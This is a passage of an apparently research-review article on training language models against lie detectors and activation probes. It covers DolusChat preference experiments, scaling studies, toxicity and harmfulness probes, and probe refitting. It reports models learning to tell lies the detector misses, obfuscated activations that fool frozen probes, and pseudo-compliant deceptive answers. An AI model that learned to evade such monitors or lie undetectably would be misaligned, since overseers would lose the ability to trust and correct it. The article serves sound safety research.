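Random checks by experts have the same break-even point, so experts would have to check more than a third of all responses to deter lying. A detector is therefore attractive when lies are rare. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, a tenth of 120,000 responses are lies, and a detector fitted on 300 lies catches 80% of lies while flagging 5% of honest responses. The scheme needs 18,000 expert reviews, including those used to find the 300 lies. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of lies, too few to deter lying. When half of the responses are lies, the detector loses this advantage. A detector that is fitted on 3,000 lies and catches 80% of lies then needs 54,600 reviews, and the same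 number of random checks would catch 46% of lies, which is enough to deter lying.

### What exploration does

Cundy and Gleave first trained the model to imitate the preferred responses, which produced a reference model, and then trained it further with one of two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy and makes the preferred response in each stored pair more likely relative to the other. In GRPO, which is on-policy, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

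With GRPO, more than 85% of responses were lies once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. With DPO, the share of lies rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. The table compares three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, with the original model.

| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Responses that were lies |
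|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model already lied in 22% of its responses. Cundy and Gleave checked these lies by hand and found them real, though many were trivial or came from prompts in which someone was forcing the assistant to lie. A DPO model that lies in just under 25% of its responses has therefore resisted bad labels without becoming more honest than the original. The turning point for GRPO is uncertain, since different passages of the paper put it at a true positive rate of about 60%, 70% or 75%.

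Under GRPO, lying was rewarded more than honesty even when the detector's true positive rate was far above the break-even point of one third, because the detector's misses aren't random. A true positive rate of 70% means that the detector catches 70% of the lies in DolusChat, but the model's reward during training depends on how many of its own lies are caught. The model tries many responses, so it can move towards those with the lowest risk of detection. If it tells only lies that the detector misses, each gets a reward of 2, however many other lies the detector would have caught. DPO gives the model only one pair per question, so the model can learn from the labels that lies often win but has little chance to learn which ones do.

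A rough calculation suggests that exploration is only part of the explanation. Suppose the model starts by lying in a fifth of its responses. With a true positive rate of 70%, 39% of its groups of eight responses would contain at least one missed lie. With a rate of 95%, only 8% would. But Cundy and Gleave's runs generated about 150,000 responses, or nearly 19,000 groups, so well over a thousand groups would still contain a missed lie, giving the model plenty of opportunities to learn to evade the better detector too. However, training would reinforce those lies only if the reward model also scored them highly.

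### The reward model and the KL penalty

The model in training is exposed to the detector only indirectly, through a reward model that learns about the detector from the labels. At a true positive rate of 57%, those labels include about 25,000 missed lies. At 95% they include about 2,900, so the reward model has far fewer examples from which to learn what the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave examined this with a second reward model, which they trained directly on the true rewards. It scored nearly all truthful responses correctly, whichever detector was used. It recognised more of the lies the detector missed when its training data contained more of them. It caught about 70% when the detector's true positive rate was 60%, 55% when it was 70%, and 35% when it was 88%. Using this reward model made the final model less honest. Models trained with GRPO became honest only when the detector's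 true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% with the ordinary reward model.

They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the share of lies rose from about 25% to about 90% as the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, while the reward model's recognition of missed lies improved much less. But reinforcement learning can amplify a small advantage over many updates, so the two changes need not be proportional.

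The KL penalty also mattered for GRPO. At a true positive rate of about 68%, around 90% of responses were undetected lies when the penalty's weight $\beta$ was below 0.05, and the share fell steeply as $\beta$ increased. At a true positive rate of about 91%, $\beta$ made much less difference. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, $\beta$ made no clear difference for DPO, whose models lied in fewer than 10% of responses even at very low $\beta$. At the lowest $\beta$, GRPO's responses all followed one template, so anyone who read a few dozen would probably have noticed. At the default of 0.1, they were varied and fluent, so they were harder to recognise as a trick.

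The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows that the good results may be fragile. A missed lie earns a reward 1 higher than the truth, so training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a missed lie over a truthful response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, the default. At the default, if the reward model had learned the rewards perfectly, the optimal policy would lie more often than it told the truth, even if the reference model told only one missed lie for every 20,000 truthful responses. The models trained with the best detectors at this setting were still honest, presumably because the reward model had seen too few missed lies to recognise them, or because training stopped far short of the optimum. Cundy and Gleave give the first explanation for their results at 91%. They also warn that larger reward models may need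 fewer examples, and that developers of reasoning models are using ever smaller values of $\beta$.

### How the lies got past the detector

The detector always read the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. To see what the detector responds to, Cundy and Gleave took one question about a museum exhibit and varied the answer. When a few small edits made a lie true, the detector's estimated probability that the answer was a lie fell from over 0.9999 to almost zero. The same lie in slang, in verse or in Russian still scored above 0.999. So the detector responded at least partly to the answer's meaning.

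It also responded to style. A lie written by hand to sound like the dataset's honest responses scored only 0.07. Three answers from a GRPO-trained model scored 0.12 or less, although all were at least partly false. The lowest-scoring one mixed a false statement with some true admissions.

These habits may have misled the judge as well as the detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's original instructions with stricter ones that count misleading omissions as deception. For a model trained with a 70% detector, the judge classified 57.5% of responses as deceptive under the original instructions and 74% under the stricter ones. A person labelled the 33 disputed responses without knowing either verdict, and agreed with the stricter one on 28. For the untrained model, the figures were much closer,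 at 23.5% and 30%. The lie rates in the 2025 study are therefore probably too low, particularly for models that had learned to evade the detector.

The DPO model in the table gave truthful responses 85% of the time, but its detector scores were clearly higher than those of the dataset's honest responses. A developer who lowered the threshold to catch its remaining lies would also flag many truthful responses. Training had made the detector less useful on this model, even though the model hadn't learned to evade it.

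### Larger models

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment with five Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a close relative of GRPO and left out DPO because they wanted the setting most likely to produce deception. The same $\beta$ lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, so they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15. Runs with a fixed $\beta$ gave very similar rates of undetected deception.

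The main measure is undetected deception, the share of all responses that are lies the detector misses. With labels from a detector that caught 99% of lies, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. For Llama, the decline with model size was clear when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, even excluding the 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained only once at each setting because of cost. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99% but absent at 70% and below.

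The detector caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, yet 14% of responses were undetected lies. This is partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues always measured undetected deception at a threshold of 0.999, which caught only about 80% of the dataset's lies in the 2025 study. Some of the lies counted as undetected may therefore be ones that the labelling detector would have flagged.

Increasing model size has two opposing effects on lying. At true positive rates of 80% or less, larger reward models were more likely to score an undetected lie above an honest response, which should make the trained models lie more. But larger models were also more honest before training. The stricter judge classified about 80% of the smallest models' responses as deceptive, partly because small models make things up, and less than 20% of the largest models' responses. The KL constraint keeps each trained model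 close to its reference model, so a model that starts out more honest is more likely to be honest after training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated the two effects with a regression for each of fourteen sets of experiments. In twelve, the effect of the reward model's preference for undetected lies did not differ significantly from the effect of the reference model's own dishonesty. They describe this as only suggestive, because model size and other variables affect both. Still, it means the fall from 34% to 14% is weak evidence that detectors themselves become harder to evade in larger models. A large model that started out dishonest would be a better test.

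They also checked whether their choice of activations had affected the results. For the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, they fitted a new probe on the trained model's activations and measured undetected deception again. The results matched those of the original probe to within the variation between runs, so a change in the activations is unlikely to explain the undetected lies. However, they fitted both probes using the same dataset, so the new one could easily share the original's weaknesses for certain kinds of wording.

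The KL divergence of 0.15 is twice the figure reported for the final training run of Olmo 3, an open model, but Hollinsworth and colleagues note that very aggressive reinforcement learning may exceed 0.15. They did not test reasoning models, or reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which makes up a growing share of training.

### When the detector meets unfamiliar data

In these experiments, the detector was fitted on the same dataset it later labelled. Developers will often have to fit it on whatever labelled lies are available. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also labelled DolusChat using detectors fitted on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple true and false statements. Undetected deception stayed close to the level reached with the original detector, especially for larger models and true positive rates of 90% or more, but the number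 of honest responses flagged changed.

In a summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give the false positive rates at a true positive rate of 90%. The last column converts these rates into expert reviews of honest responses.

| Model | Detector fitted on | Honest responses flagged | Expert reviews per 100,000 honest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 300 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 3,700 |
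| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 14,000 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 1,900 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 43,000–67,000 |

If one response in ten is a lie, a dataset with 100,000 honest responses also contains about 11,000 lies, of which the detector flags 10,000. With the DolusChat detector for Llama, 97% of the responses the experts review would be lies. At the top of the range for Qwen, 87% would be honest, and the experts would have to read more than two thirds of the dataset.

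The models remained about as honest because the experts corrected the detector's mistakes, so a false positive leads to a review but doesn't change the reward. The comparison also fixes the true positive rate on the new data at 90%. A developer without labels for that data wouldn't know which threshold achieves this rate, and could end up with a detector that misses so many lies that the model gets more reward for lying than for being honest.

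How often a detector flags honest responses depends on which lies it was fitted on. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted detectors on two selections from MASK. One included cases in which the model denies facts given in its prompt, much as in DolusChat. The other instead included cases in which the model repeats a known falsehood after a challenge, and detectors fitted on it flagged many more honest responses. Asking Llama afterwards whether it had answered truthfully, and reading the activations at the reply "Yes", greatly improved transfer from TrueFalseFacts. The same method made detectors worse for Qwen.

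A detector can degrade as much when the author of the responses changes as when the topic changes. The responses in DolusChat came from other models, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also had each Llama model write its own truthful and deceptive responses to the same prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a detector trained on DolusChat's responses flagged more than half of the model's own honest responses at high true positive rates. A detector trained on the 70-billion-parameter model's own responses kept false positives low up to a true positive rate of 90%.

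Even with a matching detector, however, the models often gave deceptive responses when the true positive rate was low. When both the detector and the training data were drawn from the model's own writing, the 8-billion-parameter model gave deceptive responses to 84% of test prompts at a true positive rate of 64%, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so for 78% at a rate of 60%.

### Training without expert reviewers

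Both studies also tested a variant called SOLiD-Defer, in which the developer gives every response the detector flags a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. The developer needs no experts after fitting the detector. With 120,000 responses, half of them lies, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 expert reviews.

The two versions differ only in how they treat honest responses that the detector flags. If the detector flags both responses in a pair, each is equally likely to be labeled as preferred. If it flags only the honest one, the lie is labeled as preferred 95% of the time. Cundy and Gleave found that the variant produced mostly honest models at true positive rates of 80% to 90%, but that lying increased again between 90% and 100%, where false positives became common. They suspected that the reward model was learning about the detector from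 the false positives. These results were early, and one model at a 95% true positive rate had a much higher lie rate than the others.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this increase. In their runs, both versions ended with roughly 10% to 20% undetected deception at true positive rates of 90% or more, although results were noisier at lower rates. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector flagged only about 10% of honest responses even with the threshold set to catch every lie, so most honest responses still got their usual reward. The variant also performed about as well as the original when a detector fitted on MASK flagged about half of the honest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that clearly honest responses may still have earned more on average than borderline ones, but they didn't test this.

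Another possible reason is that the labels, though much noisier without expert review, still favour honesty on balance. Suppose the detector catches 99% of lies, flags half of the honest responses, and flags the two responses in a pair independently. By a simple calculation, the truthful response would win about 68% of the comparisons, compared with 87% if experts reviewed the flags.

This depends on every pair containing a lie. In ordinary preference data, most pairs would contain two honest responses. With a false positive rate of 43%, the detector would flag exactly one response in about half of those pairs, and the flagged response would lose 88% of the time, even if it was the better answer. Training would then teach the model to avoid whatever triggers the detector in honest responses, such as a certain tone or subject. This effect could not appear in either study, because no pair in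 DolusChat contains two honest responses.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Hollinsworth and colleagues usually had to instruct their own models to be deceptive to get enough lies from them. The test data also included spontaneous lies, told without that instruction, 271 from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 from the 70-billion-parameter model. The detectors ranked an instructed lie above the truthful response to the same prompt in 90% to 100% of cases, but did so for spontaneous lies in only 53% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

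Both figures are far below the break-even point of one third. Under the reward scheme in these experiments, a spontaneous lie would average about 1.7 with the smaller model's detector and 1.9 with the larger model's, compared with 1 for the truth. A model could therefore get more reward from the lies it already tells than from the truth, without exploring. The overall true positive rate doesn't show this because nearly all the lies used to calculate it were instructed.

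Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle, misleading by omission, euphemism or selective framing. In several, the damaging fact was almost as plain as in the truthful response. Some may be closer to clumsy answers than to lies. But low-cost reviewers are also most likely to reward lies that are subtle.

A detector that has learned mainly from instructed or artificial lies may be tracking something that merely accompanies lying in those data. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models, half of them written in the role of someone who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed to separate true answers from false ones when both appeared under the same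 role. (They count a false answer in such a role as a lie, which is a broader definition than most, because they care about the harm to users.)

To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. In the second, earlier examples make the false answer the more likely continuation. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes a falsehood. Every existing probe failed at least one test. They then fitted a simple linear probe on elementary facts, plus examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests.

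The second test matters especially for training, which makes well-rewarded responses more likely. If a probe partly measures how likely a response is, and it reads the activations of the model being trained, it could come to score a rewarded lie as more honest simply because the model now tells that lie more often. A probe that reads the original model's activations, as in both SOLiD studies, avoids this.

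Better data may fix some of these faults. Hollinsworth and colleagues called for more diverse collections of deception, and in October 2026 researchers from the same organisation released one. *Telling FIBS* describes 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half honest and half deceptive, with controls for length so that a probe can't use it to tell them apart. Probes fitted on more of the data better detected hidden sabotage by AI agents in unfamiliar settings. The best reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark, slightly ahead of the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

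The new probes also detected lies that can't be identified from the text alone, a kind that DolusChat leaves out. Two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, which was true for one and false for the other, and a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. A frozen copy has neither model's goal, so a developer trying to catch such lies would have to give up the protection that both SOLiD studies relied on. The collection still has some of the old weaknesses, since most of its scenarios are artificial and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain reasoning.

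## Toxicity and harmfulness probes, frozen and refitted

The lie detectors in the preference experiments read an unchanged copy of the model, so training did not alter the activations they read. Other researchers have trained models with toxicity or harmfulness probes and then tested the probes on the trained model's own activations. Toxicity and harmfulness are easier to label than truth, because a judge can usually recognise them from the text alone. The findings about how training moves activations relative to a linear probe should also apply to truth probes, since they depend on the probe's arithmetic and not on what it detects, but reliable labels may be harder to get for truth.

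An early probe penalty targeted sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users rather than be accurate. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted a penalty for them from the reward. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic. They applied the probe to the reward model rather than to the language model being trained, so the language model could influence the penalty only through the text it produced.

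### Choosing training pairs with a toxicity probe

Wehner and Fritz used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever wrote anything toxic. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. Their probes were logistic regressions on layer 20 activations, averaged over each response.

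For preference training with DPO, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. The response with the lowest toxicity score became the preferred one, and the one with the highest became the rejected one. The scores came from the text classifier in one run, a single probe in another, and the average of ten probes in a third. Before training, 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

| Source of the scores | Toxic responses after training | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
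|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three runs reduced toxicity, and the training probes still worked afterwards. Unexpectedly, probes did worst on the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training helps preserve the features that the probe reads, because the model needs them to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Labels from a text classifier would not create that need.

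The procedure suggests a simpler explanation for the high AUROCs. Wehner and Fritz scored every pair once, on the original model, before training began. DPO then used only the text of the two responses and the label marking the preferred one. If the classifier and the probe had picked the same pairs, the two runs would have been the same apart from random variation. Because the scores were already fixed, the model could not improve them by changing its activations, so training never rewarded it for evading the probe.

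The classifier put no pressure on the probes either, so the lower AUROCs in that run need another explanation. Chance may account for some of the gap. The test set of 100 has so few toxic responses that the margin of error is roughly 0.17 for the AUROC of 0.770 and roughly 0.10 for the 0.926, so those two could differ by chance. The gap between 0.770 and 0.992 is harder to explain by sampling error, but Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with only one random seed, and another run might have come out differently.

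The same text classifier chose the training pairs in that run and later decided which responses counted as toxic. Training against it may have left mainly responses near its threshold, which would be hard for any probe to rank. A weaker version of the researchers' explanation could also be right. A probe picks pairs that lie far apart along its direction, so learning to prefer one response over the other could strengthen that direction even though the labels never change. One could separate these explanations by scoring new pairs on the changing model every few hundred steps. The AUROC should stay high if preference training itself protects the probe, and start to fall if the fixed labels protected it.

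Many of the pairs in this design probably contained no toxic response, a case that the lie-detector experiments could not test. If toxic responses were spread evenly over the comments, about 27% of the groups of five would contain none, and the probe would have to choose between harmless replies. This did no obvious damage to the model's general ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was about 37 in all three runs.

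### Penalising a frozen probe on fixed text

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma to imitate toxic comments and added a penalty equal to a frozen probe's estimated probability of toxicity. The gradient passed through the probe into the model. They had in mind a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered social media data without picking up its tone.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
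|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Penalty from ten probes in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty had little visible effect on behaviour. A difference of three responses in 100 is well within sampling error, and both penalised models were much more toxic than the model was before training (22%). Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 didn't consistently reduce toxicity. Across three ways of combining ten probes, toxicity ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty.

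This is less surprising given the set-up. The model was trained to reproduce text written by someone else, so it couldn't lower the penalty by writing something milder. It could only change its activations, and the rest of the loss trained it to predict toxic words. The form of the penalty may also have made it less effective. Wehner and Fritz penalised the probe's probability, whose gradient almost vanishes when the probe is confident. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is about 25 times smaller than at 0.5.

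The training probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, which Wehner and Fritz read as partial evasion. A fresh probe reached 0.973, so toxicity was still linearly readable, which fits their reading. But the fall is smaller than its margin of error, and a frozen probe can also lose that much through training unrelated to the probe.

### How much a probe decays without any pressure

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much probes decay after routine model updates, none of which used a probe's score. Duan fitted linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and tested them again after the updates. Compressing the weights to lower precision hardly affected the probes. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the median AUROC fell by 0.037, and 43% of the combinations of model, probe, layer and update lost at least 0.05.

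The losses depended heavily on the probe's target. Across all updates, including compression, the median AUROC of harmfulness probes fell by 0.024. It fell by only 0.005 for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resembled them, and by 0.089 for probes that detected personal information. A small loss in AUROC can also accompany a large drop in detection at a strict threshold. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the share of harmful prompts that the harmfulness probes caught fell by 10 percentage points at the median.

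The toxicity probe's loss under a gradient penalty was about the same as Duan found with no penalty. The imitation-only run by Wehner and Fritz is a closer control, but the difference between it and the penalized run was too small to be conclusive.

Probes refitted on the updated models regained most of the lost accuracy, so fine-tuning had usually moved the information without destroying it. Duan also tried mapping the new activations back to the old ones without labels, as suggested earlier, and in a targeted test this repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. A developer of a truth probe could use the same method after ordinary fine-tuning, when new labelled lies are hard to collect. It might work less well after training that specifically penalised the probe's score.

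### Refitting the probe at every step

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* put probes under much stronger pressure by testing whether training against a probe alone could make a harmful model harmless. The experiments therefore used two models that comply with dangerous requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 never had safety training of this kind, and Llama 3 8B Instruct had undergone "abliteration", which removes the direction in the activations that triggers refusals.

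At each of 50 steps, the model wrote responses to eight harmful and eight benign prompts. A harmfulness probe scored every token in these responses at layer 19, and the loss for a token with score $z$ was $\max(0,\,1+z)$. The gradient passed through the probe into the model's weights. Nothing rewarded or penalised the words directly, so the text could change only through the effect of the altered activations on later layers and later tokens. A KL penalty kept the model close to the original on ordinary instructions, but it did not apply to harmful prompts, so the model could change its behaviour there without incurring it.

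The study compared three ways of treating the probe:

- A frozen probe stayed as it was throughout.
- A continuously refitted probe went on learning from its current weights after every step.
- A reinitialised probe started again from scratch after every step.

Both kinds of refitting used the same 1,500 labelled texts every time, so nobody had to label anything after the start. For each refit, the researchers ran these texts through the changed model, recorded the new activations and fitted the probe to them. In the theory of repeated refitting, by contrast, the texts and labels change.

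The table gives results for a single linear probe and for a set of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any one of them does. StrongREJECT measures how much usable harmful help a response gives, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores here are from 40 prompts that were not used to choose when to stop training. The AUROCs are for newly trained linear probes.

| Probe used in training | Mistral, StrongREJECT | Mistral, fresh AUROC | Llama, StrongREJECT | Llama, fresh AUROC |
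|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear, continuously refitted | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear, reinitialised | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Set of 16, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Set of 16, continuously refitted | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Set of 16, reinitialised | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful help. This is an example of obfuscated activations, which change so that a probe no longer detects a behaviour even though it continues. The obfuscation was mild and was mostly the uniform drop in scores described earlier. With refitted probes, harmful help fell sharply in both models.

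How the developer refits the probe doesn't seem to matter much. Continuing from the old weights worked better in some runs, and starting from scratch worked better in others. The same Llama model, trained against the continuously refitted linear probe, scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in another on the same 40 prompts, so differences of about 0.1 mean little. Replacing the loss with cross-entropy or changing the number of probes in the set also made little difference.

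Refitting helps because it cancels any shift that lowers all scores equally. Suppose harmful text scores 2 on average and harmless text −2. If every score drops by 3, harmful text scores −1, the loss is zero and a frozen probe puts no further pressure on the model. Refitting moves the probe's boundary back between the two groups, so harmful text scores 2 again and the penalty returns. To keep the penalty low, the model has to make its responses more like the harmless texts, and the most direct way to do that is to write harmless responses.

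The fixed texts help because each refit uses examples of real harm. But the model being trained wrote none of them, so a refitted probe has the same blind spot as the fresh probes discussed earlier. In these runs, a separate judge given only the text confirmed that the responses had become less harmful.

Fixed labels are also less reliable for lies than for harmful content. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful regardless of the model, but the label on a stored lie can become wrong if training changes what the model represents as true. Refitting on that label would then train the probe to classify a sincere mistake as a lie.

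### What the models wrote instead

A probe's score doesn't specify what a good response looks like. In the harmfulness experiments, the selected models trained against continuously refitted probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses. The models often gave a harmless answer to a related question, such as offering legal ways to pay less tax when asked about evading it. Others showed what the researchers call pseudo-compliance, giving responses that look like the requested harmful help but contain nothing usable.

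A large share of responses were broken, particularly from Mistral. Asked how to post fake customer reviews, one model announced a strategy and then counted up from 1 until it reached its length limit. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 conference abstract with the same design, mentions only the coherent alternatives. StrongREJECT gives broken text a low score because it is unusable, so Mistral's score of 0.01 partly reflects broken responses. The damage seems to have been confined to harmful prompts, since the selected models kept at least 95% of their original average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

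Pseudo-compliance is the more worrying result for a truth probe. A response that claims to contain a working script but doesn't is misleading. A harmfulness probe should not flag it, because the script doesn't work, so training against such a probe can replace harmful help with a kind of deception. A model trained against a truth probe might similarly learn to avoid false statements by saying very little.

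The change in behaviour was only partly robust. In a test that started the model's reply with a promise of step-by-step instructions, Llama's StrongREJECT score was 0.14 after training against the continuously refitted linear probe, compared with 0.59 for Meta's original safety-trained version. Repeating the abliteration raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but had almost no effect on the models trained against continuously refitted probes.

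But fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations undid the training. The score of the Llama model trained against the refitted set of probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama stayed close to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that later training easily overrides the small update that made the model harmless. If honesty learned from a probe is as fragile, a developer would have to remeasure the lie rate after every later round of training, even training unrelated to honesty.

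### The same method with deception probes

The same researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, against continuously refitted deception probes. They fitted the probes on instructed lies from Liars' Bench, read 16 layers at once and trained for 30 steps. They measured honesty on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark.

| Probe used in training | Honest responses on MASK |
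|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| One linear probe | 63% |
| Set of 16 non-linear probes | 70% |
| Set of linear probes | 75% |

These runs produced coherent responses, unlike the harmfulness runs. When asked to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a secret congressional hearing. The trained model replied that the animal was real and offered evidence. This reply passed the test for honesty, although its story about museum staff first labelling the skeleton as *Diplodocus* appears to be invented.

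The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the most honest checkpoint from each run using the same 100 prompts they used to report the results. If training had done nothing and the errors at 30 checkpoints were independent, the best checkpoint would reach about 57% by luck. Since the checkpoints share the same prompts, their errors are unlikely to be independent, so luck probably contributes less than that. Luck could explain much of the rise to 63%, but could hardly explain a rise to 75%. The honesty results also cover only continuously refitted probes, so they don't show that refitting was necessary.

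Detection accuracy before training was a poor guide to which probe would work best in training. In the harmfulness experiments, the single linear probe and the set of non-linear probes separated the original models' activations about equally well, but training against the set led to less harmful models when the researchers refitted it continuously. A developer who wants to train against a truth probe therefore can't choose one by its AUROC alone.

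Fresh linear probes still separated instructed lies from honest responses almost perfectly after training, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99 compared with 0.99 before. They did much worse on MASK, where the lies are told under pressure and are closer to what a developer wants to catch. There, a probe fitted on instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 even on the original model, 0.72 after training against the single probe, and 0.69 after training against the non-linear set. With 100 examples of each kind, these small falls could be due to chance.

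These AUROCs are also the best over all layers, so a drop at one layer would not show. In the harmfulness runs with reinitialised probes, some later layers became harder to probe. A monitor installed at one of those layers would lose accuracy, even though a developer could find another layer that still worked.

### Does an acceptable alternative explain the difference?

Refitting the probe does not always keep a property readable. An experimenter trained a toy network on a task that it could solve only by continuing to use a penalised variable. The variable became hard for a linear probe to read (AUROC 0.62), even though the probe was refitted frequently. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) also shows that language models can learn to evade some activation monitors.

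One difference between the toy network and the models in the harmfulness study is that the toy network could not succeed at its task without the variable that the probe penalised. Mistral and Llama could lower their penalty by writing something harmless, and they lost no reward by doing so, because no part of the training rewarded harmful help. In the terms used earlier, the cost $b$ of behaving well was close to zero for them and prohibitive for the toy network.

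However, an acceptable alternative is not enough by itself. The models trained against frozen probes had the same harmless responses available, but they mostly kept helping with harmful requests. Gaming the probe was also easy for them ($g$ was close to zero), because a general drop in scores satisfied it. Refitting the probe raised $g$. The two results suggest that a developer needs both a probe that is hard to satisfy without changing behaviour and a better behaviour that the rest of the reward doesn't penalize.

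The toxicity penalty and the lie-detector experiments fall between these extremes. Gemma was being trained to imitate toxic comments, so the main loss worked against any reduction in toxicity, and the model's behaviour hardly changed. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, models could always tell the truth but received less reward for it than for a lie the detector missed, and some learned to tell such lies. Neither case fits the pattern exactly. Gemma's penalty may have been too weak to force a choice between behaving better and evading the probe, and Cundy and Gleave's detector ran on a frozen copy of the model.

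These experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question. The toy network was tiny and very unlike a language model. The harmfulness runs lasted only 50 steps and involved 800 responses, and with longer training the model might have learned to evade a refitted probe. A direct test would keep the model, the refitted probe and the length of training the same, and vary only the extra reward for the behaviour the probe penalises. If the alternative is what matters, the probe should keep working while that reward is small and start to fail as the reward grows.

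Truth probes will often be in the less favourable position, because developers mostly want them for cases where lying is rewarded, such as when a user prefers flattery or a task is easier to fake than to finish. Sometimes the model doesn't know the answer, and the only honest response is to admit it. If admitting it earns no task reward, the model has no rewarded alternative to lying on those questions, however often the developer refits the probe.

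## Probes for factual correctness as a reinforcement learning reward

Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT by rewarding it for withdrawing or correcting its own hallucinations (false claims presented as fact), and used probes to grade how well it did so. They report 58% fewer hallucinations. They all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the method.

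*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, found the opposite. Its probe recognised correct solutions to an arithmetic game almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy fell by more than half when the probe became the reward.

In both studies, the labels came from outside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims with web searches in the first study, and a program checked the arithmetic in the second. The probes were therefore trained to predict whether an answer is correct, rather than whether the model believes it, and should give a low score to wrong answers that the model believes.

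### How a false claim becomes a reward

Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma for long answers about subjects such as medicine, law and history. Each answer then went through four steps:

1. A localisation probe marks the parts of the answer that make checkable claims.
2. A classification probe estimates the chance that each claim is false. Any claim that scores at least 0.7 goes on to the next step.
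3. A separate prompt tells the model that the claim may be false. The model decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation.
4. One of two reward probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimates the chance that the continuation resolved the error.

In one example, Gemma described Babe Ruth as a 12-time World Series champion. The correction begins "actually, let me check that" and gives the right number, seven.

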